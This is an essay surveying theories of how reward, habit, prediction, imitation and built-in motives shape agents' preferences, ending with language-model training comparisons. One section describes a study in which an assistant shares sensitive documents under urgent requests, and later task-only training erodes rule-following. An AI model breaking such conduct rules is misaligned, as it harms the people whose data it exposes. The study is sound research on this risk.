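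Memory doesn't help with some constrained goals. Suppose a bird wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of death at 5% or less. A safe patch offers 1 unit of food at no risk, and a risky patch offers 3 units at an 8% risk. The risky patch exceeds the limit, so the bird should choose the safe one. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the bird stays in its nest, with no food and no risk, or goes to a patch it picked beforehand. The risky patch now gives an average risk of 4%, which is within the limit, and an average of 1.5 units of food instead of 0.5, so the bird should pick it. The independence axiom rules out this reversal, because the bird has the same chance of staying in the nest whichever patch it picks.

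The bird also has trouble keeping to its plan. If the coin sends it out, the risky patch again carries an 8% risk, so a bird that reapplied its limit would go to the safe patch instead. Bowling and colleagues find it hard to see why the best way to continue should depend on what could have happened but didn't. A defender of the limit could reply that it applies to the whole plan, like an annual limit on risk. Whether such goals refute the reward hypothesis therefore depends on whether they are reasonable, which we can't determine from the theorem.

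### Is a single reward enough for intelligence?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximize reward. For example, an agent might get a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn to recognize pebbles, understand the tides, use tools and persuade people to help. They argued that a single reward can also represent several objectives, by giving each one a weight and adding them up.

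In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that an intelligent agent needs a list of rewards, one for each objective. They regard a single reward as a special case, a list with only one entry, whereas Silver and his co-authors regard problems with several objectives as the special cases.

Maximizing a weighted sum of goals can't produce every good compromise, whatever the weights. Suppose an animal can live boldly, with 10 units of food and 0 of safety; timidly, with 0 of food and 10 of safety; or cautiously, with 4 of each. An animal that needs both should live cautiously. But with equal weights of 0.5, the bold and timid lives each score 5 and the cautious life scores 4. If the weights are unequal but add up to 1, the cautious life still scores 4, and one of the extremes scores more than 5.

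This is a good argument against fixed weights, but a single reward doesn't have to use them. If the animal's utility is the smaller of its two totals, a designer can reward each step by the amount that step raises the smaller total. The cautious life then earns 4 and the other two earn nothing. The animal has to keep track of its totals, just as the thirsty animal had to observe its thirst. Strict priorities are still a problem, since no utility function represents them when amounts vary continuously.

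Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals have many objectives. Eating salt, for instance, affects taste receptors, signals from inside the body and receptors that detect how concentrated the blood is. They add that pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and conclude that one reward signal couldn't cover both. But a reward function could penalize a minute of severe pain much more than a minute of hunger.

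They accept that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may represent something like a common currency, but object that its exchange rates change with the animal's needs. This is also mainly a problem for fixed weights, because a reward that depends on the body's state changes the exchange rates automatically.

Separate rewards have a clearer advantage when an agent's priorities change. Suppose an agent has learned that a valley provides 8 units of food and 1 of water, while a lake provides 2 of food and 6 of water. If it gives food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.5, the valley is worth 8.5 and the lake 5. If the weights are swapped, the valley is worth 5 and the lake 7. An agent that stored the amounts separately can recalculate and go to the lake at once, while one that stored only the totals, 8.5 and 5, would have to learn the values again. But the first agent still has to put food and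 water on a common scale before it can choose.

Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. An agent that cared only about pebbles might do great harm to get more of them. A designer could include harm in a single reward, but would have to get the trade-off right in advance. If a driverless car has separate objectives for travel time, energy use and harm, people can see which trade-off led to a bad decision and adjust it.

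### One distance from all the set points

Keramati and Gutkin combine an animal's needs before it learns anything, since they reward it for reducing its drive, the overall distance from its set points. Their formula for the drive has two adjustable exponents. For two needs it is:

drive = (hunger^n + thirst^n)^(1/m)

Hunger and thirst here are the distances from each set point. If n and m are both 2, the drive is the straight-line distance, and the first unit of food is worth no more to a very hungry animal than to a slightly hungry one, as long as neither is thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by setting n > m > 1.

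Take n = 4 and m = 2, and an animal with a hunger of 3 and a thirst of 2. Its drive is √(81 + 16) = 9.85. A unit of food lowers its hunger to 2 and its drive to √(16 + 16) = 5.66, for a reward of 4.19. A unit of water lowers its thirst to 1 and its drive to √(81 + 1) = 9.06, for a reward of only 0.79. The animal should therefore eat first. The reward from food also depends on how much it eats and on both of its needs:

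| Hunger | Thirst | Units of food eaten | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.19 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 5.73 |

Food is worth more to a hungrier animal and less to a thirstier one. Keramati and Gutkin compare the effect of thirst to findings that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and that a shortage of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Two units of food are also worth less than twice as much as one. The animal should therefore prefer one unit for certain to an even chance of two or none, which is worth 2.86 on average. One formula covers all these effects, which is impressive, but its exponents are free parameters, so the fit is weaker evidence than a prediction would be.

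The animal also has to discount later rewards. Suppose one course of action takes its drive from 10 to 6 and then to 2, for rewards of 4 and 4. Another lets the drive rise to 15 before it falls to 2, for rewards of −5 and 13. Both add up to 8, so an animal that didn't discount would be indifferent between recovering steadily and getting much worse first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the steady recovery is worth 7.6 and the other course 6.7. Keramati and Gutkin proved that with discounting, the policy that earns the most reward also keeps the total discounted drive lowest.

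This result holds only if the animal judges correctly what food and drink do for its body. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty birds learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach. Both reduce thirst, so if reward depended on the actual fall in drive, the birds would have learned to peck for both. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate the benefit, which could also explain why animals like saccharin.

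### A separate learner for each need

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (Dulberg et al., 2023) compares two kinds of simulated agent that had to keep several bodily quantities near their set points. One kind had a separate learner for each need, and the other had a single learner with one combined measure of success. The agents with separate learners explored more without any added incentive to do so, adapted better when the environment changed, and coped better with a larger number of needs. One plausible reason is that a neglected need gains influence and leads the agent to try places it would otherwise not have tried, while a single learner can settle into a routine that works only under current conditions.

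*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the learners are independent until the agent has to select an action, when they compete. One way to settle the competition, proposed by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars in 2003, is to add up the values that the learners assign to each action. The agent then has a common currency when it chooses, even though each learner's reward concerns only one need. With policy-gradient learning, the reward combines several needs, but the agent chooses without a common currency.

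Adding up the values can lead to a worse choice if each learner's value is calculated as if that learner will control all later choices. Suppose one path leads to 5 units of food and 5 of water, and another leads to a fork where the agent can get either 8 units of food or 8 of water. The hunger learner and the thirst learner each value the fork at 8, so it scores 16 against 10 for the first path. The agent goes to the fork and gets only 8 units in total.

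Russell and Zimdars showed that the agent can avoid this mistake if each learner bases its values on what the whole agent actually does. If the agent takes the food half the time, each learner's value for the fork is 4. The fork's total is then 8, so the agent takes the first path.

### Two goals when all copies share the same luck

Selection can also determine how an agent settles conflicts between its goals. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that must either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two acts. Each copy of the agent that took the rewarded act leaves the same number of new copies, and the others leave none.

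In the main example, the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and conduct in the rest, and the rewarded act is the same for all copies in a generation. Suppose each copy that does the rewarded act leaves two new copies, and the others leave none. If 80% of copies do the task and 20% choose conduct, the population is multiplied by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 when the task is rewarded and by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 when conduct is. Over five typical generations, with the task rewarded four times and conduct once, the population is multiplied by 1.6⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.62.

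| Share of copies that do the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Growth over five typical generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.10 |
| 80% | 68% | 2.62 |
| 70% | 62% | 2.30 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The 80/20 mixture grows fastest, although each copy succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. More generally, if f is the share of copies that do the task and each success leaves m copies, the long-run growth rate is:

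growth rate = log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

This is highest when 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.8. If every copy does the task, the whole population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

If we compare the average number of descendants instead, having every copy do the task beats the 80/20 mixture. A population that does this has a 33% chance of surviving five generations, and would then be 32 times its original size. Its average size is therefore 10.5 times the original, compared with 4.7 times for the mixture, even though it usually goes extinct. McNamara and Houston used the average number of future offspring as their currency for small birds. This suits dangers that each bird faces separately, such as hawks, but not a drought that affects every bird at once.

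The mixture is best only because the copies doing the task all succeed or fail together. If each copy's outcome were independent, about 80% of those doing the task would succeed in every generation, so every copy should do it. Brennan and colleagues calculate that if the outcome is shared in only half of the generations, 88% of copies should do the task.

A reward of 1 for each success would also lead every copy to do the task. We could instead divide that reward by the share of copies that took the same act. When 80% do the task, the task is worth 0.8/0.8 = 1 on average and conduct is worth 0.2/0.2 = 1, so no copy gains by switching. When 90% do the task, the task is worth 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 and conduct is worth 0.2/0.1 = 2, so copies gain by switching to conduct. A single reward can therefore produce the best mixture, but it has to depend on what the other copies do.

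### Fixed weights or learned trade-offs?

Brennan and colleagues then compare two ways to set the mixture when there are many kinds of situation. In their example, someone asks an assistant to share a document. More is at stake in the task when the request is more urgent, and more is at stake in conduct when the document is more sensitive.

With fixed weights, the probability of sharing depends on a weighted difference between the two:

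P(share) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × urgency − b × sensitivity))

In their simulation, urgency and sensitivity each take 12 values from 0.25 to 3, which makes 144 situations. People sometimes reward sharing when sensitivity is below 2, but never when it is 2 or more. The best weights are a = 2.18 and b = 2.98. With these weights, a sufficiently urgent request makes the assistant likely to share even a document it should never share. For a document with a sensitivity of 2.5, the probability of sharing is 0.5% at an urgency of 1, 29% at 3, and over 99% at 6, which is outside the simulated range.

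The alternative is to learn the trade-off in each situation by counting:

P(share) = (1 + times sharing was the rewarded act) / (2 + times the situation arose)

After 139 encounters in which people never rewarded sharing, a learner shares with probability 1/141, or 0.7%, however urgent the request. By then, populations that learn in this way grow about 0.5% more slowly per generation than the best possible mixture, while those with the best fixed weights grow about 7% more slowly. But the learners did worse than the fixed weights for roughly the first 1,260 generations, and they share half the time in a situation they have never met.

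The learned policy does better than the fixed policy because it can fit each of the 144 situations separately, while the fixed policy has only two weights for all of them. The advantage doesn't come from keeping the two goals apart, since, as Brennan and colleagues point out, one could also calculate the same policy from a single score for each act. A designer who knew what people reward could do just as well with a fixed rule that included a cut-off at a sensitivity of 2.

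Later training can also undo what an agent has learned. Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times and people rewarded only its conduct. If it then trains in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, its probability of breaking the rule reaches one half after 100 more encounters. Someone who checks one randomly chosen copy at each new encounter will probably see a violation within the first 12. A built-in prohibition would prevent this, but it is dangerous if the designer is wrong about what people reward. If people reward the forbidden act 5% of the time, a population that never does it lasts 20 encounters on average.

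Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the simulated environment. A network that learned to predict which act people would reward and kept training on its whole history came close to the best mixture. Networks trained by a policy-gradient method to repeat their own rewarded acts moved towards always taking the act people rewarded more often. That policy is best for a single copy but would eventually wipe out the population.

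The case for matching the environment's frequencies depends on the strong assumptions that the chance of the environment rewarding each act stays the same, that every copy meets the same situation and outcome, and that a copy that takes the wrong act leaves no descendants. If copies that wrongly refused a task could still leave some descendants, the best policy might be never to do the task, even if people occasionally rewarded it. The model also assumes so many copies that even a tiny probability of an act guarantees that some of them take it. With only 100 copies, a strong bias against an act can be nearly as fatal as never taking it.

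Fast growth also doesn't guarantee that people are served well. In the 80/20 example, 68% of the time people get the act they would reward. Copies that always did the task would raise that to 80%. The learned policy also approaches whatever its environment rewards, so Brennan and colleagues warn that a badly designed environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as a good one teaches good conduct.

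## How does reward compare with other ways of learning?

Brennan and colleagues' networks came closer to the best policy when they predicted which act people would reward than when they repeated acts that had brought reward. Agents can also learn without reward, by repeating what they did before, acting so that their expectations come true, or copying others. Some of their goals may also be built in. Some of these processes could create new preferences, while others may only preserve or spread preferences that began with reward.

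### Repetition

People often keep doing something after they have stopped wanting the result. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes one explanation, that habits come from model-free learning and so depend on stored values that can be out of date. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, propose instead that taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to repeat it, whatever the outcome.

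Pauli et al., in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, describe a learning rule of this kind. A simple version is:

habit strength of the action taken: add learning rate × (1 − its strength)

habit strength of every other action: subtract learning rate × its strength

Suppose the rat with two levers starts with a habit strength of 0.5 for each, and the learning rate is 0.1. Pressing the water lever twenty times in a row raises that habit's strength to 0.94. The rat then drinks its fill elsewhere and presses the water lever again. This press is unrewarding, so it would lower the lever's value if the rat stored values, but under the repetition rule it makes the habit slightly stronger.

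But the rule gives the rat no reason to prefer water in the first place. If the rat's chance of pressing each lever equals the strength of its habit for that lever, the first press is equally likely to raise or lower the strength of the water habit by 0.05. Luck could eventually make the rat favour one lever, but that lever is as likely to be the one for food as the one for water.

Miller and colleagues' model reproduces several known features of habits. For example, animals may keep working for a food that has lost its value, or keep pressing a lever when the food arrives whether they press or not. The model also explains why animals tend to repeat their choices, which may be partly why Richman and colleagues' mice stayed with food or water for so long. However, the researchers tested the idea in a computer simulation and not in living animals, as The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests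 habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) points out.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a possible basis for the rule in the brains of mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, and got a reward if it then went to the correct side. Dopamine in the ventral striatum followed the pattern of a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and an unexpectedly large or small reward made no significant difference.

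The signal in the tail resembled an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its habits predicted that action. For the rat with a water habit of 0.94, pressing the water lever again produces an error of only 0.06, while pressing the food lever produces an error of 0.94. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task. It was smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had made the last time it heard the same sound, and larger when white noise replaced a familiar sound.

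The researchers then used light to release dopamine in the tail while mice were choosing a side. Over the session, the mice became more likely to choose that side after hearing the sounds. The stimulation did not change the choice in progress, and it had no effect when it came at the outcome. The mice did not seek out or avoid a place where they received it, so they apparently didn't find it pleasant or unpleasant.

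Learning by repetition still depended on reward in Greenstreet and colleagues' model. A simulated agent that learned only by repetition kept choosing left and right about equally. An agent that learned only from reward mastered the task, and one that used both learned faster. The mice fitted this pattern. Those that lost the tail of the striatum before training learned more slowly than intact mice and never became as accurate. In intact mice, switching off neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

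Defenders of reward can accept all this. Greenstreet and colleagues themselves suggest that repetition stores the long-term value of actions an animal first took for a reward, and protects those actions from short-term changes. They cite evidence that such associations can last more than 100 days without reward.

A stronger challenge comes from a study of people, *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024), which trained 220 participants over several days. In one task, the researchers varied how often people chose each item independently of how much reward it brought. In another, they told people what to choose and gave no reward. More frequent choices during training led to stronger habits at the test, and the researchers concluded that habits may form without external reward.

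People may still find it satisfying to follow instructions correctly, and choosing an item can make people like it more. Researchers could test whether people would pay more for the items they had chosen often. If not, repetition would have changed their choices but not how much they value the items. The laboratory measure of habit was not clearly related to the everyday habits people reported, so it is uncertain how much repetition alone explains outside the laboratory.

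### Prediction

Animals also learn about events that bring no reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that as rats learned to predict neutral cues and, later, rewards, their dopamine tracked errors in both kinds of prediction. Predicting an event does not by itself give a rat a reason to prefer that event to another. Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, goes further and uses prediction instead of reward to explain choice.

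According to this theory, an agent has a model of the world that includes what it expects to observe. A healthy animal expects to be warm and well fed, so cold and hunger count as surprises, and it acts to make its observations match its expectations. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, conclude that "value is evidence", meaning that an outcome is valuable if it supports the agent's model. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, ask whether a theory of adaptive behaviour needs reward at all.

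The agent minimises a quantity called free energy, which is never less than the surprise of its observations. *Embodied Object Representation Learning and Recognition* writes it as:

free energy = complexity − accuracy

Complexity is how far the agent has to move from its earlier beliefs, and accuracy is how well its new beliefs predict what it observes. When it chooses a plan, the agent instead minimises the free energy it expects to result:

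expected free energy = −(expected log probability of the outcomes) − (expected information gain)

The probability in the first term is high for outcomes the agent prefers. *Deep Active Inference and Scene Construction* calls the two parts of the formula instrumental value and epistemic value.

Consider the animal with utilities of 6 for water, 4 for food and 1 for rest. We can convert these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each utility and dividing by the total:

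| Outcome | Utility | Probability | Logarithm of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6 | 87.6% | −0.13 |
| Food | 4 | 11.8% | −2.13 |
| Rest | 1 | 0.6% | −5.13 |

The logarithms are the original utilities minus 6.13. If the animal must choose between certain food and an even chance of water or rest, the food has an expected free energy of 2.13 and the gamble 2.63. It chooses the food, as it did when it maximized expected utility.

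If the gamble would also show the animal which of two equally likely places has water, that information is worth the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. This lowers the gamble's expected free energy to 1.94, so the animal gambles. If its utilities were twice as large, the gap between the two options without the information would be 1 instead of 0.5. That is more than the information is worth, so the animal would take the food. Active inference therefore needs a common scale with a fixed unit, so that the agent can weigh information against food and water.

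In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) explains that theorists obtain this result by stipulating that an outcome's utility equals the logarithm of its probability. He describes this way of planning as ordinary Bayesian decision theory in different notation, in which an agent uses its beliefs to maximize expected utility. On that reading, active inference still uses utilities, written as probabilities.

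The theory's best evidence is that people and animals seek variety and information beyond what immediate reward would explain. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015), Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues found that people tended to keep their options open, and that a model that minimized surprise fitted their choices better than one that only maximized utility. Also in 2015, Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin reported that monkeys would give up some water to learn the result of a gamble sooner, although they couldn't use the information to change it. A reward-based theory would predict similar choices if it counted information as a reward. The evidence counts against theories in which only food, water and the like are rewarding, but it doesn't show that agents learn without reward.

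Critics had objected that an agent that only avoided surprises would find a dark room and stay there. The philosopher Andy Clark replied that living creatures expect to explore. Spurrett (2012), in *What is to be Done?*, accepts this as part of an answer, but points out that an animal that expects to eat, avoid predators and reproduce still has to decide where to forage and how much danger to accept for food, which a list of expectations doesn't settle.

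An active inference theorist can settle trade-offs between food and danger by giving each combination of the two its own probability. If an outcome with more food and slightly more danger gets a higher probability, the animal will take the risk. But the probabilities then serve the same purpose as McNamara and Houston's exchange rate between food and danger, and someone still has to explain where they come from.

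In *The utilitarian brain*, Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023) argue that preferences can't be ordinary expectations, because people often want things they don't expect. A student may study for an exam they will probably fail, and people have died for political causes they thought were hopeless. Doctors want a test that rarely misses cancer, even though few of the people they screen have it, because a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm.

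Reducing uncertainty can't replace utility either. Someone choosing between a familiar, decent restaurant and a new one that could be great or terrible would learn more at the new one, but would avoid a bad surprise at the old one. To know which matters more, we need to know how much they care about a good meal. Hemmatian and colleagues suggest valuing an action in two parts:

value = α × (expected utility after the action − present utility) − β × prediction error

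The prediction error here is the difference between the outcomes the agent predicts given the action and those it would predict otherwise. The weights α and β can change with the situation. For example, a student might care more about learning while practising and more about the grade during the exam.

This criticism applies to theories that try to derive preferences from ordinary predictions. Hemmatian and colleagues exempt models that keep a separate set of probabilities for preferred outcomes. Such a model can describe the student who wants to pass and expects to fail, but it does so by adding what amounts to a utility function.

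Separating probability from utility also matters for learning. If an agent learned its preferences from how often things happened, someone who grew up without basic goods should come to prefer going without them. Gershman uses the example of poverty to show that likely events can have low utility. People often come to like familiar things a little more, but this doesn't make them want whatever is most common. Active inference explains how an agent could pursue the outcomes it prefers, but doesn't by itself explain how the agent came to prefer them.

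### Pattern completion

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, propose that people usually act by completing patterns they have learned from their society. Their model treats a person as having something like a large language model in the brain. To decide what to do, the person works out what sort of situation they are in and how they see themselves. They then predict how someone like that would usually behave in that situation, and do it.

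In one of Leibo and colleagues' examples, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation of this story is that she eats the apple, so she does. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have the same effect, but it would also affect her choices at other meals.

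The model gives each possible continuation a probability. For instance, Alice might have an 80% chance of eating the apple and a 20% chance of eating the banana. These numbers put her actions on one scale, but they measure how well each action fits the pattern rather than how good it is for her. The model's environment has no reward.

Customs with no practical benefit are the best evidence for this theory. People care a great deal about which hand to use for a greeting or what colour to wear to a funeral. Leibo and colleagues describe religious dissenters who accepted persecution rather than change how many fingers they used to make the sign of the cross. People follow many customs automatically, such as speaking more quietly indoors. Children of two or three can infer a rule after seeing people follow it once, whereas learning by trial and error would require them to break the rule and experience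 the consequences.

Defenders of reward would answer that approval is a reward and disapproval a punishment. Leibo and colleagues themselves explain norms by patterns of approval and disapproval. The dissenters' opponents made them suffer, but other dissenters presumably admired them. A child could also learn a rule by watching what happens to others, as long as the child cares about the consequences.

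An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing newcomers a group in which most people do one thing but only a rarer action earns approval. Newcomers who copy the usual behaviour would do the common thing, while those who seek approval would do the rarer one. Even if newcomers chose the rarer action, that might not refute pattern completion, because they could be completing the pattern "people like me try to win approval". In Leibo and colleagues' model, a person can also ask what the rational thing to do would be, and so act like someone who weighs up rewards. The general theory is therefore hard to test unless researchers specify in advance which pattern a person has learned.

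Leibo and colleagues want to explain preferences instead of taking them as given, which suggests an objection to theories based on reward. If we say Alice likes apples because eating them is rewarding, we have assumed a reward and still need to explain why apples are rewarding to her. This objection is stronger against someone who invents a new reward for every new taste than against a theory with a few inborn rewards. Singh and colleagues' simulations show how a search for higher fitness could find such inborn rewards, and temporal-difference learning shows how other things can acquire value by leading to them.

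Pattern completion is a plausible explanation of how preferences spread between people, but it has a similar gap, because it doesn't explain where many of them come from. In the example, the model starts with the fact that "Alice likes to eat apples." If she learned to like apples from her community, we still have to explain why the community likes them. An accident may be enough to start a custom such as greeting people with the right hand, which copying can then maintain. But an accident is a poor explanation for why people in so many societies like sugar. Copying others also can't explain why Pompilio and Kacelnik's starlings preferred the key they had used when hungry, since their training with the two keys differed only in how hungry they had been.

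### Built-in motives

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman argued in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009) that an agent can have goals without expecting any reward from them. In his account, a mechanism in the agent produces a goal when a certain condition occurs, just as a reflex produces a blink when a puff of air hits the eye. The agent doesn't need to know why the goal is useful or feel pleasure on achieving it. Evolution could preserve the mechanism because ancestors who had it left more descendants.

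A goal, unlike a reflex such as blinking, leaves the choice of movement open. Suppose that seeing an unfamiliar object gives a young animal the goal of finding out what is behind it. The animal can walk around the object, push it over or climb it, and it can drop the goal if a predator appears. An observer can distinguish this from a reflex by blocking the animal's usual route and seeing whether it finds another.

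Imprinting is a good candidate for a built-in motive. Newly hatched chicks and ducklings follow a conspicuous moving object, usually their mother, without first learning that following brings food or warmth. In 1963 Joseph Kovach and Eckhard Hess found that chicks less than a day old could follow a model more when given electric shocks, although punishment normally discourages an action. But the shocks may have frightened the chicks and made the model more comforting.

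Seeing an imprinted object can also be a reward. In 1960 Neil Peterson reported that ducklings learned to peck a key that made one appear. Defenders of reward can therefore say that evolution gave ducklings an inborn reward for being near their mother, much as the best reward in Singh and colleagues' experiment led agents to open empty boxes. The two explanations differ most clearly before the first reward, when an agent with a built-in goal can already pursue it but one that learns only from reward must still discover which actions bring reward. The rats that approached a cue for salt when they first became short of sodium may have been pursuing a built-in goal, although they could also have anticipated that salt would now taste good.

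An agent with several built-in goals still has to choose between them. In *Motives, Mechanisms, and Emotions* (1987), Sloman proposed that separate mechanisms compare motives. These mechanisms could use a single scale or a collection of rules, such as putting escape before exploration. An agent with built-in motives therefore does not need reward to produce a goal, but it may still need a common currency to choose among its goals.

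New preferences are harder to explain this way. The same trigger may produce a goal about a new object, as when a duckling imprints on a person. An agent might also acquire new triggers, but a theory would then need a learning process to explain which ones. Otherwise, someone could explain any new taste by supposing that the agent has a mechanism for it.

### Imitation and reward in language models

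Animals usually learn by several methods at once, which makes the methods hard to compare, but researchers can train copies of the same language model in different ways. Imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning, makes the model more likely to produce the words in a set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and a policy-gradient method makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

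Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most powerful AI systems had learned by imitating human language rather than through reinforcement learning. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more, particularly for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested how well each method carried over to new rules. In one task, a model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". Both methods started from the same model, which had already imitated some examples:

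| Task with the new rule | Accuracy at the start | After more imitation | After learning from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Street directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Imitation made the model worse under the new rules, while reward made it better. But the model needed some imitation first, because otherwise it didn't give its answers in a form the program could score.

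*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the failure to the training examples. If every example has the same instructions, a model can ignore them and still imitate the answers perfectly. Training on more varied instructions greatly improved imitation on a version of the card game and on a box-pushing puzzle. Adding worked reasoning to the examples helped with harder problems, and the two changes together matched or beat reinforcement learning. The original result is therefore evidence against imitating a narrow set of examples, but not against imitation in general.

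Imitation can also work better than reward when the teacher is very good. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek compared the two methods on a model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. A copy that imitated answers from R1, DeepSeek's much larger model, solved 72.6%. However, R1 had learned to solve such problems largely through reinforcement learning, so the copy's success depended indirectly on reward. Similarly, Greenstreet and colleagues' mice used reward to find the right action and then kept it through repetition.

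The comparison also shows why it is hard to say which method needs less data. The smaller model imitated about 800,000 examples. A model that learns from reward doesn't need example answers, but it needs a way to score its own, and it may have to make very many attempts. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained a small model on many attempts at a single problem. The model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, about the same improvement as training on 1,200 problems produced, although part of the gain came from formatting answers correctly.

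One problem can be enough for imitation too. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning on One Problem* (2025) trained models to imitate a stronger model's criticisms of many attempted solutions to one problem. They improved about as much as models trained with reinforcement learning, with about a twentieth of the computation. In both cases the models probably had most of the ability already, so these results are better evidence of how easily training can bring out an existing skill than of how much data it takes to create a new one.

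Learning from reward has a clearer advantage in preserving what a model already knows. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught language models new skills in mathematics, science and using software tools, either through reward or by training on example answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models that learned from reward had lost less of their performance on other tasks.

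Reward and imitation can differ in how far they move a model from its original behaviour. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, a different correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers the rest of the time. If reward removes the wrong answers without changing the balance between the correct ones, the model will give A 80% of the time and B 20%. If the model instead learns to imitate a teacher who always gives B, it has to stop giving A, the correct answer it used most.

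Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation with a small network that classified pictures of digits as even or odd. Any digit of the correct kind counted as a correct answer, so many sets of answers were equally accurate. They worked out which correct answers were closest to the network's original behaviour and trained it to imitate those. It then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to reduce forgetting because the model learns from answers it already tends to give, not because a reward signal protects old skills.

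*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) supports this explanation in language models. The researchers showed a model an example of a good answer and used its improved responses to train the same model to answer without the example. The model practised on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but received no reward. It learned new tasks better and forgot much less than it did with ordinary imitation.

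These experiments measure skills, so they bear only indirectly on preferences. They do show that how a model learns what counts as a good answer is separate from whose answers it practises on. It can learn from a teacher or from reward, and in either case it can practise on its own answers or someone else's.

### The methods side by side

In this table, a new preference means one that the agent did not already have, even if other agents had it.

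| Method | What it needs as input | Does it need a common scale? | Does it explain new preferences? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | The agent's actions and a reward for their results | Yes, during learning, if it adds up different kinds of reward | Yes, for things that lead to existing rewards | It needs another explanation for the first rewards |
| Repetition | The agent's past actions | No | Partly: it strengthens choices the agent has already made | It strengthens bad choices as readily as good ones |
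| Active inference | A model of the world and a set of preferred outcomes | Yes, the logarithm of probability | Only with an account of how preferred outcomes change | Its preferred outcomes do the work of utilities |
| Pattern completion | Memories and examples of how people behave | Only a scale of how likely each action is | Yes, when they spread from other people | It can fit almost any behaviour after the fact |
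| Built-in motives | Conditions that trigger goals | Not to produce goals, but possibly to choose between them | Only if the agent can apply old triggers to new things or acquire new triggers | It can require a separate mechanism for each goal |
| Imitation of examples | Good answers from a teacher | No | Yes, if the teacher's answers express them | It depends on the quality and variety of the examples |
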